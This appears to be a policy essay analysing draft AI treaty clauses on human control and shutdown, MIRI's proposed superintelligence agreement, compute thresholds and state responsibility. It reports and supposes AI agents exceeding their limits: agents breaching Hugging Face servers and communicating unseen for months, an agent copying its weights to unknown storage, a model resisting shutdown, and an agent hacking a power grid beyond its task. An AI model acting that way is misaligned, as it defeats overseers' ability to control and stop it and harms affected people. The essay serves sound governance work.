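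The termination principle gives a more sensible answer if it tests whether the operator can stop the system even when the model doesn't cooperate. A company that shuts a model down by instructing it to stop relies on the model to obey, unlike one that cuts off the computers from outside. The developer in this case should have to report the result and show that its shutdown works against a model that resists. It should be in breach only if it conceals the result or continues without fixing the shutdown.

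#### An agent that copies itself as part of an authorised backup

Suppose a company lets an agent manage its servers and back up everything on them each night, including the agent's own weights. The Global Call's wording allows this because a human authorised it. The Beijing wording may not, because the backup has human approval but no human assistance, which would be hard to provide every night.

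An agent that makes nightly backups of an AI model might rent space from another provider when its usual storage is full. This follows the purpose of its instructions but creates a copy that nobody at the company knows about. A general authorisation to "keep backups" would cover this, so authorisation should state the destination, the number of copies and an expiry date. The treaty should also distinguish stored copies from running ones, because a stored copy does nothing until someone or something starts it, while a running copy outside the operator's view may be impossible to shut down. These limits would allow the nightly backup but prohibit the copy on rented storage, although the remedy for an honest mistake could be as simple as deleting the extra copy.

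#### A laboratory that approves its own automation

A laboratory's models could propose experiments, write the code, train successors and check the results while a human clicks "approve" at each stage. A reviewer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. The Global Call's wording permits this arrangement, since a human explicitly authorises each step. The Beijing wording may not, because it also requires human assistance, and clicking "approve" hardly counts as that.

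The Future Society reports that the Athens participants expected any limit on self-improvement to be contentious, but they discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. That ban would be clear, but it wouldn't affect this laboratory, which trains each new model separately.

A cap on the share of research done by AI would be no better, because nobody knows how to measure that share. Regulating a few major decisions is more practical than regulating hundreds of small ones. Before the laboratory starts a large training run for a more capable successor, named people would have to explain in writing what has changed and what could go wrong, and an outside evaluator would question them. If they could not answer without asking the model, the approval would not count. This would slow the laboratory down, and companies that believe they are in a race would resist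 it. It would also leave small improvements unregulated, though many of them together might matter as much as one large run.

### Is "meaningful human control" enforceable?

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and the termination principle now applies it to AI in general. Critics can fairly object that it is too vague to enforce. A court can't tell from the word "meaningful" whether the reviewer who had 72 seconds was in control. A government that wants to protect its own laboratories will find that the reviewer was, much as the Athens participants predicted.

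The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers a better starting point. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts by itself, and each of the three verbs suggests something to test. Defenders of the broader phrase likewise reply that inspectors can measure proxies for control, such as how long a shutdown takes, how much the logs cover, and what the approval records show.

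Time to shut down is the most promising measure, since an inspector can order an unannounced drill and time it until the last copy stops. The result depends heavily on when timing starts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its alert, but that was eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A treaty should limit both the time to detect a problem and the time to stop it, because otherwise a company could comply by never looking for problems.

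Logging coverage is the share of an agent's actions that the operator records in a form the agent can't alter. It's easy to audit, but it doesn't measure whether the operator notices problems in the logs. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct its agents' activity in detail afterwards, yet the agents communicated for two months before the company understood what was happening. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with the systems' capabilities. To test detection, an inspector could plant simulated incidents in the logs and count how many the company notices.

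Approval records are the weakest of the three because they show only that someone approved a proposal, not that they understood it. An inspector can run a test here too, by planting faulty proposals among the real ones. If reviewers catch all 30 planted proposals, their true miss rate could still be close to 10%, but if they catch only five, they are clearly not in control.

The proxies are much better evidence that control is absent than that it is present. A company that fails a shutdown drill can't stop its system, but passing doesn't prove that it could do so in a real emergency, when the model may behave differently. Drafters can allow for this by having the law presume that control is absent when an operator fails any of the measures, while leaving the treaty body free to find it absent on other evidence. The vague phrase would then be useful as a backstop against companies that meet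 every numerical threshold but don't know what their systems are doing.

Disclosure also needs a rule. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and publish such cases, and came with six reports. This is a real improvement on silence, but it's voluntary, and Görgen points out that the six reports left out the Medicare breach. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, and according to Fortune that review covered only about a week.

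A clause that draws on all this might read:

1. Each State Party shall prohibit and prevent any person under its jurisdiction or control from running a covered system, in training, testing or use, unless the operator can detect a loss of control and stop every copy within the times in the Annex.
2. Before giving a covered system the means to act on other computers, the developer shall demonstrate to an independent evaluator that its isolation, logging and shutdown measures meet the Annex, including when the system tries to defeat them.
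3. The developer shall prevent a covered system from copying its weights, or from training a more capable successor, outside the limits of a recorded human approval.
4. No person shall disable these measures, except for a test in an isolated facility that the national authority has approved.
5. A developer with reason to believe that a covered system has evaded a restriction, or tried to enter a computer without permission, shall stop the activity, preserve the records, and notify the national authority and any affected owner within 72 hours.

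The first four paragraphs mostly impose duties of conduct, though the second includes a limited duty of proof. The fifth requires developers to report an escape or attempted escape but does not treat it as a breach in itself, so they have less reason to hide one. The 72-hour deadline matches the one in EU data protection law for reporting a personal data breach to the authorities. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, but in late May its employees had already seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet, so it would have missed this deadline by weeks. It would also have missed it in the Medicare case.

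The second paragraph might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Some of the flaws the agents used were unknown to everyone at the time, and an evaluator could easily have approved the test environment without finding them.

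## What a full draft treaty contains, article by article

A treaty with clauses on weapons, cyberattacks and human control also needs definitions, a governing body, inspection rights and rules for leaving. The most complete public draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The paper contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. Most of the articles limit the inputs to AI, mainly computing power and research, rather than particular uses or behaviour.

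| Article | What it does | Main precedents the drafters cite |
|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | Bans developing or deploying superintelligence | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; protocol on blinding lasers |
| II. Definitions | Defines superintelligence, training runs, chips and thresholds | A US Senate bill, for the definition of AI |
| III. Governing bodies | Creates a council of the United States and China, and a technical body | Governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
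| IV. Training | Bans large training runs and monitors medium ones | 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests; 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
| V. Existing chips | Gathers larger clusters into declared sites | Washington Naval Treaty; START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms |
| VI. New chips | Tracks chips from the factory onwards | 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF); IAEA safeguards |
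| VII. Chip use | Lets inspectors check what the chips are doing | IAEA cameras and seals; START I data from missile tests |
| VIII. Research limits | Controls or bans research that advances general AI or defeats monitoring | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| IX. Checks on research | Requires national agencies and penalties; allows interviews with researchers | A centre that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work |
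| X. Information and inspections | Protects whistleblowers and allows short-notice inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention; 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| XI. Disputes | Sets deadlines for answering an accusation | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII. Protective actions | Permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force | UN Charter; action against Iraqi and Iranian weapons programmes |
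| XIII. Reviews | Tests permitted models to see whether the limits should change | START I; IAEA reports |
| XIV. Revision | Lets the council amend the text; review conference every three years | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XV. Withdrawal | Requires a year's notice and the surrender or disabling of chips | Chemical Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty |

The drafters acknowledge that a precedent only shows that states once accepted a similar mechanism, not that it would work for AI.

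### Purpose and definitions

Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop such work in countries outside the agreement, which is more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The drafters point out that the older treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states but didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and they think even one such failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable.

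Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, and a government could always claim to be building something less capable. The article therefore treats any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation as a presumed attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

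An accuser then has to prove only the size of a training run. This makes a breach much easier to recognise, but the test is crude because it puts a company that trains an oversized translation model without permission in the same legal position as one that is trying to build superintelligence.

### The training limits

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Further training of existing models has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. The drafters think states could stop people from making large changes to those models, even ones with published weights.

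The ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the EU presumes systemic risk only at ten times the draft's limit. The drafters estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, so the agreement would freeze general AI near its present level. The precedent for setting a limit below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

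The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, and use the 10^24 FLOP threshold only as a proxy. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the premise that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. In an online discussion of the draft, one reader set the danger level at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of a frontier model. The reader wanted a secret developer to need 50 years to reach that level, allowed for a tenfold gain in efficiency, and concluded that clusters of about 64 chips could go unmonitored, compared with the draft's limit of 16. A member of the MIRI team replied that the choice of danger level explained most of the difference. The reader's danger level is 500 times the draft's, and neither is based on evidence about where danger begins.

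Monitoring in the middle band is intrusive. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, for example, would have to submit all its code, give inspectors supervised access to its training data, and use only methods on an approved list. It would also need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and either could refuse. The technical body can create exceptions for safe activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, including for runs above the ban threshold, and would need to create many to avoid a long queue.

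### Sixteen chips and the efficiency problem

Limits on training mean little if people can train in secret, so Article V requires parties to move large clusters of AI chips into declared and monitored sites. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

A cluster at the limit of 16 H100 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity, which gives the cluster 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second.

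The drafters estimate shorter times of 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed. On either estimate, someone with undeclared chips could easily pass the monitoring threshold but would need years to pass the ban. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the drafters' assumptions imply a cost of about $7,000 for a run at the monitoring threshold and $700,000 for one at the ban, which are small sums by the industry's standards.

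Owners could get around the cluster limit by pooling their clusters. Fifty clusters of 16 chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, using about $25 million of hardware. The draft therefore forbids owners from networking their clusters for this purpose and restricts research into training across separate sites. In April 2026, MIRI revisited whether covert training of this kind could undermine a halt.

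A more serious problem is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lawful run of 10^24 operations three years from now would produce roughly what takes 27 times as many, or 2.7 × 10^25, today.

The cluster limit weakens at the same rate. After three years, 16 hidden chips at 40% utilisation could match a training run banned today in about 67 days instead of five years. To keep the original safety margin, the treaty body would have to cut the unmonitored limit from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip (16/27). Inspectors would have to look for single processors, and soon for home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

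### Restricting research

This is why the draft limits research as well as hardware. Article VIII covers research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored sites, faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The technical body classifies each restricted topic as either controlled or prohibited. Governments monitor controlled research and ban prohibited research, including funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

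The drafters worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady threefold gain. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. They also fear that an entirely different way of building AI might need far fewer chips.

Article IX requires each government to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. How feasible this is depends on which people they monitor. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite an Amazon research chief who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to build a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend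 the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

Officials could probably keep track of a few thousand leading researchers. They would struggle to detect a small group testing a new training method on 16 undeclared chips, because each short run would be within the legal size limit even if the research was illegal. Article IV's list of approved methods helps a little, since a new technique would stand out in any run above 10^22 FLOP. Below that level, the draft depends on informants and intelligence.

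### Finding and tracking the chips

The chip articles are the most practical part of the draft because a handful of companies make most of the world's AI chips and the machines for producing them. Under Article VI, inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Members may sell chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell to outsiders, which gives countries a reason to join. The council can cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling. Article VII requires chips to be switched off if inspectors can't verify how they are used.

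Article V gives each party 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but under the timeline in an appendix to the draft, registering the smallest ones could take up to two years. A government acting in good faith would therefore probably miss the Article V deadline and be in breach. Article V should adopt the appendix's staged deadlines, which start with the largest clusters and work down.

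The drafters also considered destroying the world's AI chips. A country that broke away would then have to rebuild a whole industry, which would give everyone else much more time to react. The drafters decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI models, and they accepted a shorter warning instead. That warning could be very short because, by their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in under three hours.

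### Two governments in charge

Article III gives control to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so either country can block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

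The drafters compare the council to the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members and takes votes. The difference matters most when a council member is under suspicion, because Article X requires the council's consensus for a short-notice inspection. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The draft's remaining rules, such as access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any country, would mainly constrain countries that are not on the council.

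Article XI has the same weakness. A party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But finding a breach again requires consensus, so neither founding member could be found guilty without its own agreement. Each would instead be restrained by the other's intelligence services, which Article X relies on and supplies with everything the technical body learns.

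Article XII lets any party act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the suspect has joined the treaty. Except in an emergency, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage computers, seize chips or attack a facility, and it must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The treaty's council reviews each action, but either founding member could block a ruling against itself. The permission to sabotage overlaps awkwardly with a ban on autonomous cyberweapons, which a government might find very useful against a distant data centre.

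The amendment rule in Article XIV goes further than those in most treaties. An amendment takes effect once the council agrees on it, without ratification by the other parties. A country that disliked a new obligation could leave under Article XV, but only after a year's notice, and it would have to hand over its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and doesn't require a departing country to surrender equipment. The drafters say they found no ready precedent for such a requirement, and defend it with the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme.

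The fifteen articles don't specify how a state ratifies the agreement or how many ratifications are needed to bring it into force. This omission is easy to fix, but a negotiator would quickly notice it.

### The version published with the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version that accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits and the same 16-chip limit, which a footnote describes as twice the level the book calls clearly safe. Its governance arrangements are completely different.

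The book's version sets up an International Superintelligence Agency in which every party has a vote at a yearly conference. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A simple majority of the council can approve an inspection or change a threshold. The agency keeps information on lawful training runs confidential, whereas under the November draft the US and Chinese governments receive it. If the agency doesn't respond to a proposed training run within 30 days or ask for more time, the developer may go ahead. Any party may propose an amendment, but a single objection can block it.

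In other places the November draft is milder. The book's version restricts all research into forms of AI beyond machine learning, while the November draft restricts such research only if it advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. The November draft also drops the monitoring of researchers' whereabouts but keeps the monitoring of their employment. It adds the approved list of training methods and the cap on chip production.

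The November draft changes the book's wording from each party "shall not develop" superintelligence to each party "does not develop" it. Treaty lawyers usually read "shall" as the sign of a binding duty, so negotiators would want to restore it.

The earlier version is fairer to smaller countries and closer to how the chemical weapons treaty works. But it would let the other thirteen council members outvote the two governments that hold most of the world's AI computing power and order inspections in their territory. The drafters probably judged that neither government would accept this. The November version makes it easier for the two powers to join, but it gives other countries less reason to trust the result.

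### Earlier and later proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a treaty limit on computation before MIRI's draft did. It called for a moratorium on AI systems above the same figure, 10^24 FLOP, and regulation of those above 10^21. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would reach the lower threshold in 29 days, so governments would have had to regulate quite small developers.

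The 2023 text is much harsher than MIRI's in one way, because it bans the possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it would have had to withdraw the model. The text is weaker in other ways. It leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations, and governments would report their own hardware until then. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers train mostly with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that those operations don't count in full. MIRI's draft closes this gap by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

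Miotti's treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications. That could produce a quick diplomatic success, but the two states might own hardly any AI chips. Its yearly review of the thresholds suits the pace of the field better than MIRI's conference every three years, though MIRI's technical body can propose changes between conferences.

By 2026 Miotti was running ControlAI, a campaign group, and had shifted focus from a compute cap to superintelligence. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in June by Persuasion, outlines a ban but contains no treaty text. The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home, then assemble a group of countries that check on one another under a "trust but verify" regime and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders. The article doesn't define superintelligence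 or set a threshold, which probably makes the ban easier to support but would leave the difficult choices to negotiators.

| Proposal | What it bans | Who governs | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Developing, owning or using AI above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | Yearly conference of the parties; an agency to follow | Any state |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, 2025 | Superintelligence; training above 10^24 FLOP; some AI research | Conference of all parties, a 15-member council and a new agency | No stated limit; one vote each in the conference |
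| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025 | The same, with a narrower research ban | The United States and China by consensus, with a technical body | The United States and China, then others |
| Miotti, 2026 | Superintelligence | Not specified | Countries that work with the United States on a ban |

All three full texts use the figure of 10^24 FLOP, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because MIRI's two versions share most of their wording. The largest models already took more compute than that to train in 2023, and the gap has grown since.

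MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) concedes that states are unlikely to adopt the whole agreement at once and describes a gradual path. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracked its own chips. They would then exchange information regularly and later run joint trials of verification. The limits on training would start only after these steps, so a ban on superintelligence would come years after a red line on cyberattacks.

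### Objections and replies

#### It would give up too many benefits

The drafters admit that the agreement would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones, and that no government would accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate. The drafters cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 could reasonably think a halt lasting decades would sacrifice far too much.

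#### You can't ban something that doesn't exist

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* responded this way, comparing the fear of runaway AI to a familiar theme of science fiction. The response is mistaken about the law. The drafters cite the protocol that prohibited blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. The training limits also apply to large training runs, which already exist. The critic's doubt about whether superintelligence is near is harder to answer, because the whole justification for such low limits depends on superintelligence being near.

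#### Governments shouldn't ban research

The drafters agree that such bans are normally a bad idea and say they are "not excited" about this one. They think it is unavoidable because progress in methods would otherwise cancel the limit on computation, and the arithmetic supports this. But the ban might not stay narrow, since much ordinary machine learning research makes general models a little better or cheaper. In the United States, a ban on publishing might also be unconstitutional. The drafters mention a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb that could have settled whether information can be secret from the moment it is created, but the government dropped the case.

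#### It would help authoritarian governments

A state that tracks chips, inspects data centres and interviews researchers could use these powers against its critics. The drafters reply that the present course is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten of them, might hold unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, and the draft offers whistleblowers asylum and voids contracts that silence them. Their case against the present course holds only if superintelligence is near and its owner can control it. If it is far off, the surveillance would be the more immediate danger to freedom.

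#### Two countries would rule the rest

According to the drafters, the council reflects who already holds power over AI, and a small council can act quickly. It may admit more members, though MIRI writes in its summary that it might "perhaps ultimately" consist of the same two. Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for a treaty headed by the United States and China, argues that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred other countries wouldn't matter without those two. MIRI has likened the agreement to a defensive military coalition.

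This is a good argument for giving the two powers a veto over rules that bind them, but not for letting them amend other countries' obligations or for requiring a university in São Paulo to get permission from both. An international agency could approve such runs instead, as in the book's version, and negotiators could adopt that part without giving up the two-power council.

#### It depends on one way of building AI

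The chip articles assume that powerful AI needs a lot of specialised hardware. If someone finds a method that doesn't, inspectors will be monitoring the wrong sites. The drafters accept this, but reply that the agreement can restrict research into other methods and would probably work if states adopted it soon. Miotti similarly warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. If the hardware assumption fails, the agreement would have to rely on its research restrictions, which are the hardest part for inspectors to check.

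#### There is no clear way out

The halt has no end date. The drafters suggest ending it when alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods work. These conditions appear in their report but not in the treaty's articles. Miotti's 2023 treaty at least gives the future agency the power to lift the moratorium on compelling evidence.

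Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers a joint international project to build advanced AI, despite worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The drafters reject such a project as a first step because nobody yet knows how to align these systems, and an international body wouldn't either. But they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, so the two plans disagree more about when to start a joint project than about whether to have one.

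### Whether 2026 models have overtaken the thresholds

Frontier models passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute well before 2026, and the drafters deliberately set the ban's threshold below the compute those models use. The treaty's thresholds should be judged by whether they would still work if the agreement took effect now.

By the drafters' figure, the value of a given amount of computation triples each year. Over the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026, it would grow by a factor of 3^(16/12), or about 4.3. A new model trained right at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would then match one that took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. That is about the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download.

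The threefold figure may be far too low, though. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to match earlier models, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, computation would become about 235 times as effective over sixteen months, and a lawful training run could match one that had used more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period. The technical body would then have to lower the ban drastically before it had finished hiring staff.

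The larger problem is the models that already exist. The drafters wrote that, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if, before a treaty took effect, developers trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, the treaty would have to control its use as well as further training. OpenAI's Astra, which reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks, may already be such a model, and the training limits would not stop OpenAI from running it.

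The limits also do not count the computation used to run a model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines what this means for MIRI's three thresholds, since developers increasingly get better results by letting a model compute for longer. A monitored data centre with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 10^24 operations about every three days. It could lawfully run old models at that rate indefinitely, though nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a new one.

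Such a data centre could also use an old frontier model to generate training data for a small new one. The computation this takes wouldn't count towards the new model's limit, and nobody would check the method below 10^22 FLOP.

The 2026 models have therefore undermined the assumption behind the thresholds more than the thresholds themselves. A treaty concluded now would need rules on what developers may do with models they already have. The drafters expect such rules to require more invasive checks than limits on training, because it is much easier for an inspector to tell that a chip is running an old model than to tell what the model is working on. Bans on autonomous cyberattacks and on escaping human control would provide some of these rules, since they apply to a model regardless of how much computation went into training it.

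## Who is responsible for a breach, and what follows from it

Suppose a private laboratory tells one of its AI agents to forecast electricity prices in a foreign country, using only public data. Instead, the agent breaks into the grid operator's control system and changes some settings to see how prices respond. Two million people lose power for nine hours. Both countries have joined a treaty that obliges each party to prohibit and prevent such intrusions by anyone in its jurisdiction. The country that lost power, which lawyers call the injured state, wants an apology and compensation. The laboratory's government, here called the home state, replies that it did not build or launch the agent and had never heard of it.

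### When a company's conduct counts as its state's

A state injured by a breach would start from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept them as a statement of customary law, which applies to all states. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution depends on the link between the state and whoever acted, so small changes to the facts can change whether the state is responsible.

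| Facts | Is the blackout the home state's act? |
|---|---|
| The laboratory acted purely for its own business | No |
| The home state's army ran the agent | Probably, even if the agent went beyond its orders (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A law gave the laboratory government powers to police foreign intrusions, and it was using them | Probably, again even against orders (Articles 5 and 7) |
| A ministry told the laboratory to attack the grid | Yes (Article 8) |
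| A ministry hired the laboratory to study the grid, and the agent went further | Only if the ministry directed or controlled the operation (Article 8) |
| The government afterwards adopted the attack as its own | Yes, to the extent that it did so (Article 11) |

Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because it had no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in question. By that standard, subsidising a laboratory's data centre doesn't make a government responsible for everything the laboratory's agents do.

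A public accusation doesn't establish legal responsibility either. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical and political attribution from legal attribution. Only legal attribution can establish a wrongful act. The injured state may therefore know exactly which servers the agent used and still have no legal case against the home state.

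### When a state answers for its own carelessness

Even if the blackout isn't the home state's act, the state may have breached its own duty of due diligence by failing to prevent it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) traces this duty through a century of cases. The best known is the ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

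A state is in breach only if it knew of the danger, or should have, and could reasonably have done something about it. The presence of the danger on its territory does not prove that the state knew. For cyberspace, a UN expert group added in 2021 that a state must be aware of the wrongful activity or have received notice of it in good faith. The group did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks.

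The closest precedent for the blackout is probably the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a private smelter in Canada had damaged farms across the American border, and the tribunal declared that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another. But the smelter had been polluting for years, while an AI agent can do its damage in an afternoon. Everyone also knew where the fumes came from, and Canada had agreed to arbitrate.

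Lawyers also disagree about how far due diligence applies online. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" imposes a duty to take care over AI agents. Some governments treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding law and others as a voluntary norm. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in her first report, delivered in April 2026, that the legal character of due diligence is unclear.

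A treaty can remove that doubt for its own parties, but "prohibit and prevent" contains two duties that are breached at different times. A home state breaches the duty to prohibit as soon as the treaty requires a law that the state has not passed. Under Article 14 of the commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. A government could therefore neglect its laboratories for years without breaching the duty to prevent, as long as the event did not happen.

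### Why a disobedient agent fits neither rule

The law of attribution covers disobedience only within the state. Article 7 makes a state answerable for officials who ignore their orders, but it doesn't apply to the blackout, because the agent disobeyed a laboratory that wasn't acting for the state. Nor is the state responsible under due diligence if nobody in government could have foreseen what the agent would do. Even the developer may be slow to notice what an agent is doing, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case.

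When an army uses an AI agent, it may be unclear whether the agent's acts count as acts of the state. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the International Law Commission's commentary that an act of state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that an AI agent can't be a state agent under present law. The article replies that "some" requires little human involvement, and that a human nearly always configures and launches the agent. It also argues that a government has effective control over an agent it runs, because it supplies the computers and can switch them off.

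This reading is sensible for agents that governments run themselves, because otherwise a state could avoid responsibility by replacing soldiers with software. It is less convincing where an agent has escaped its operator's control, a tension the article acknowledges. It also doesn't cover the laboratory in the example, which owns its computers. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* considers an earlier stage, when a state develops or buys a military system and fails to ensure that it complies with international law. An injured state could prove this failure more easily from contracts and test reports than from what happened inside the agent.

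### Closing the gap by treaty

Article 55 lets states replace the commission's general rules with special ones. The simplest special rule, which *Treaty-Following AI* mentions, would make each party responsible for any AI agent operating from its territory, whoever runs it. There is a precedent in space law, where a 1972 convention requires a launching state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it took every care. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

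However, few states launch satellites, and they know about every launch. A government can't keep a similar register of every AI agent, and many would refuse to accept liability for all the harm their software companies cause abroad. States would be more likely to accept a narrower rule. Developers of the most capable systems would have to report warning signs to their government, and a government that didn't require or read those reports could not plead ignorance. In the blackout case, the injured state would then only have to show that the reporting system was missing or neglected.

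International lawyers paid much more attention to such questions in 2026. That September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to technology leaders' warnings about it. Harold Hongju Koh had advised the US government on its treaties as the State Department's legal adviser. The warnings could also serve as evidence, because a government will find it harder to call an AI system's escape unforeseeable once the chief executive of the company responsible for it has said publicly that the company's systems might escape control.

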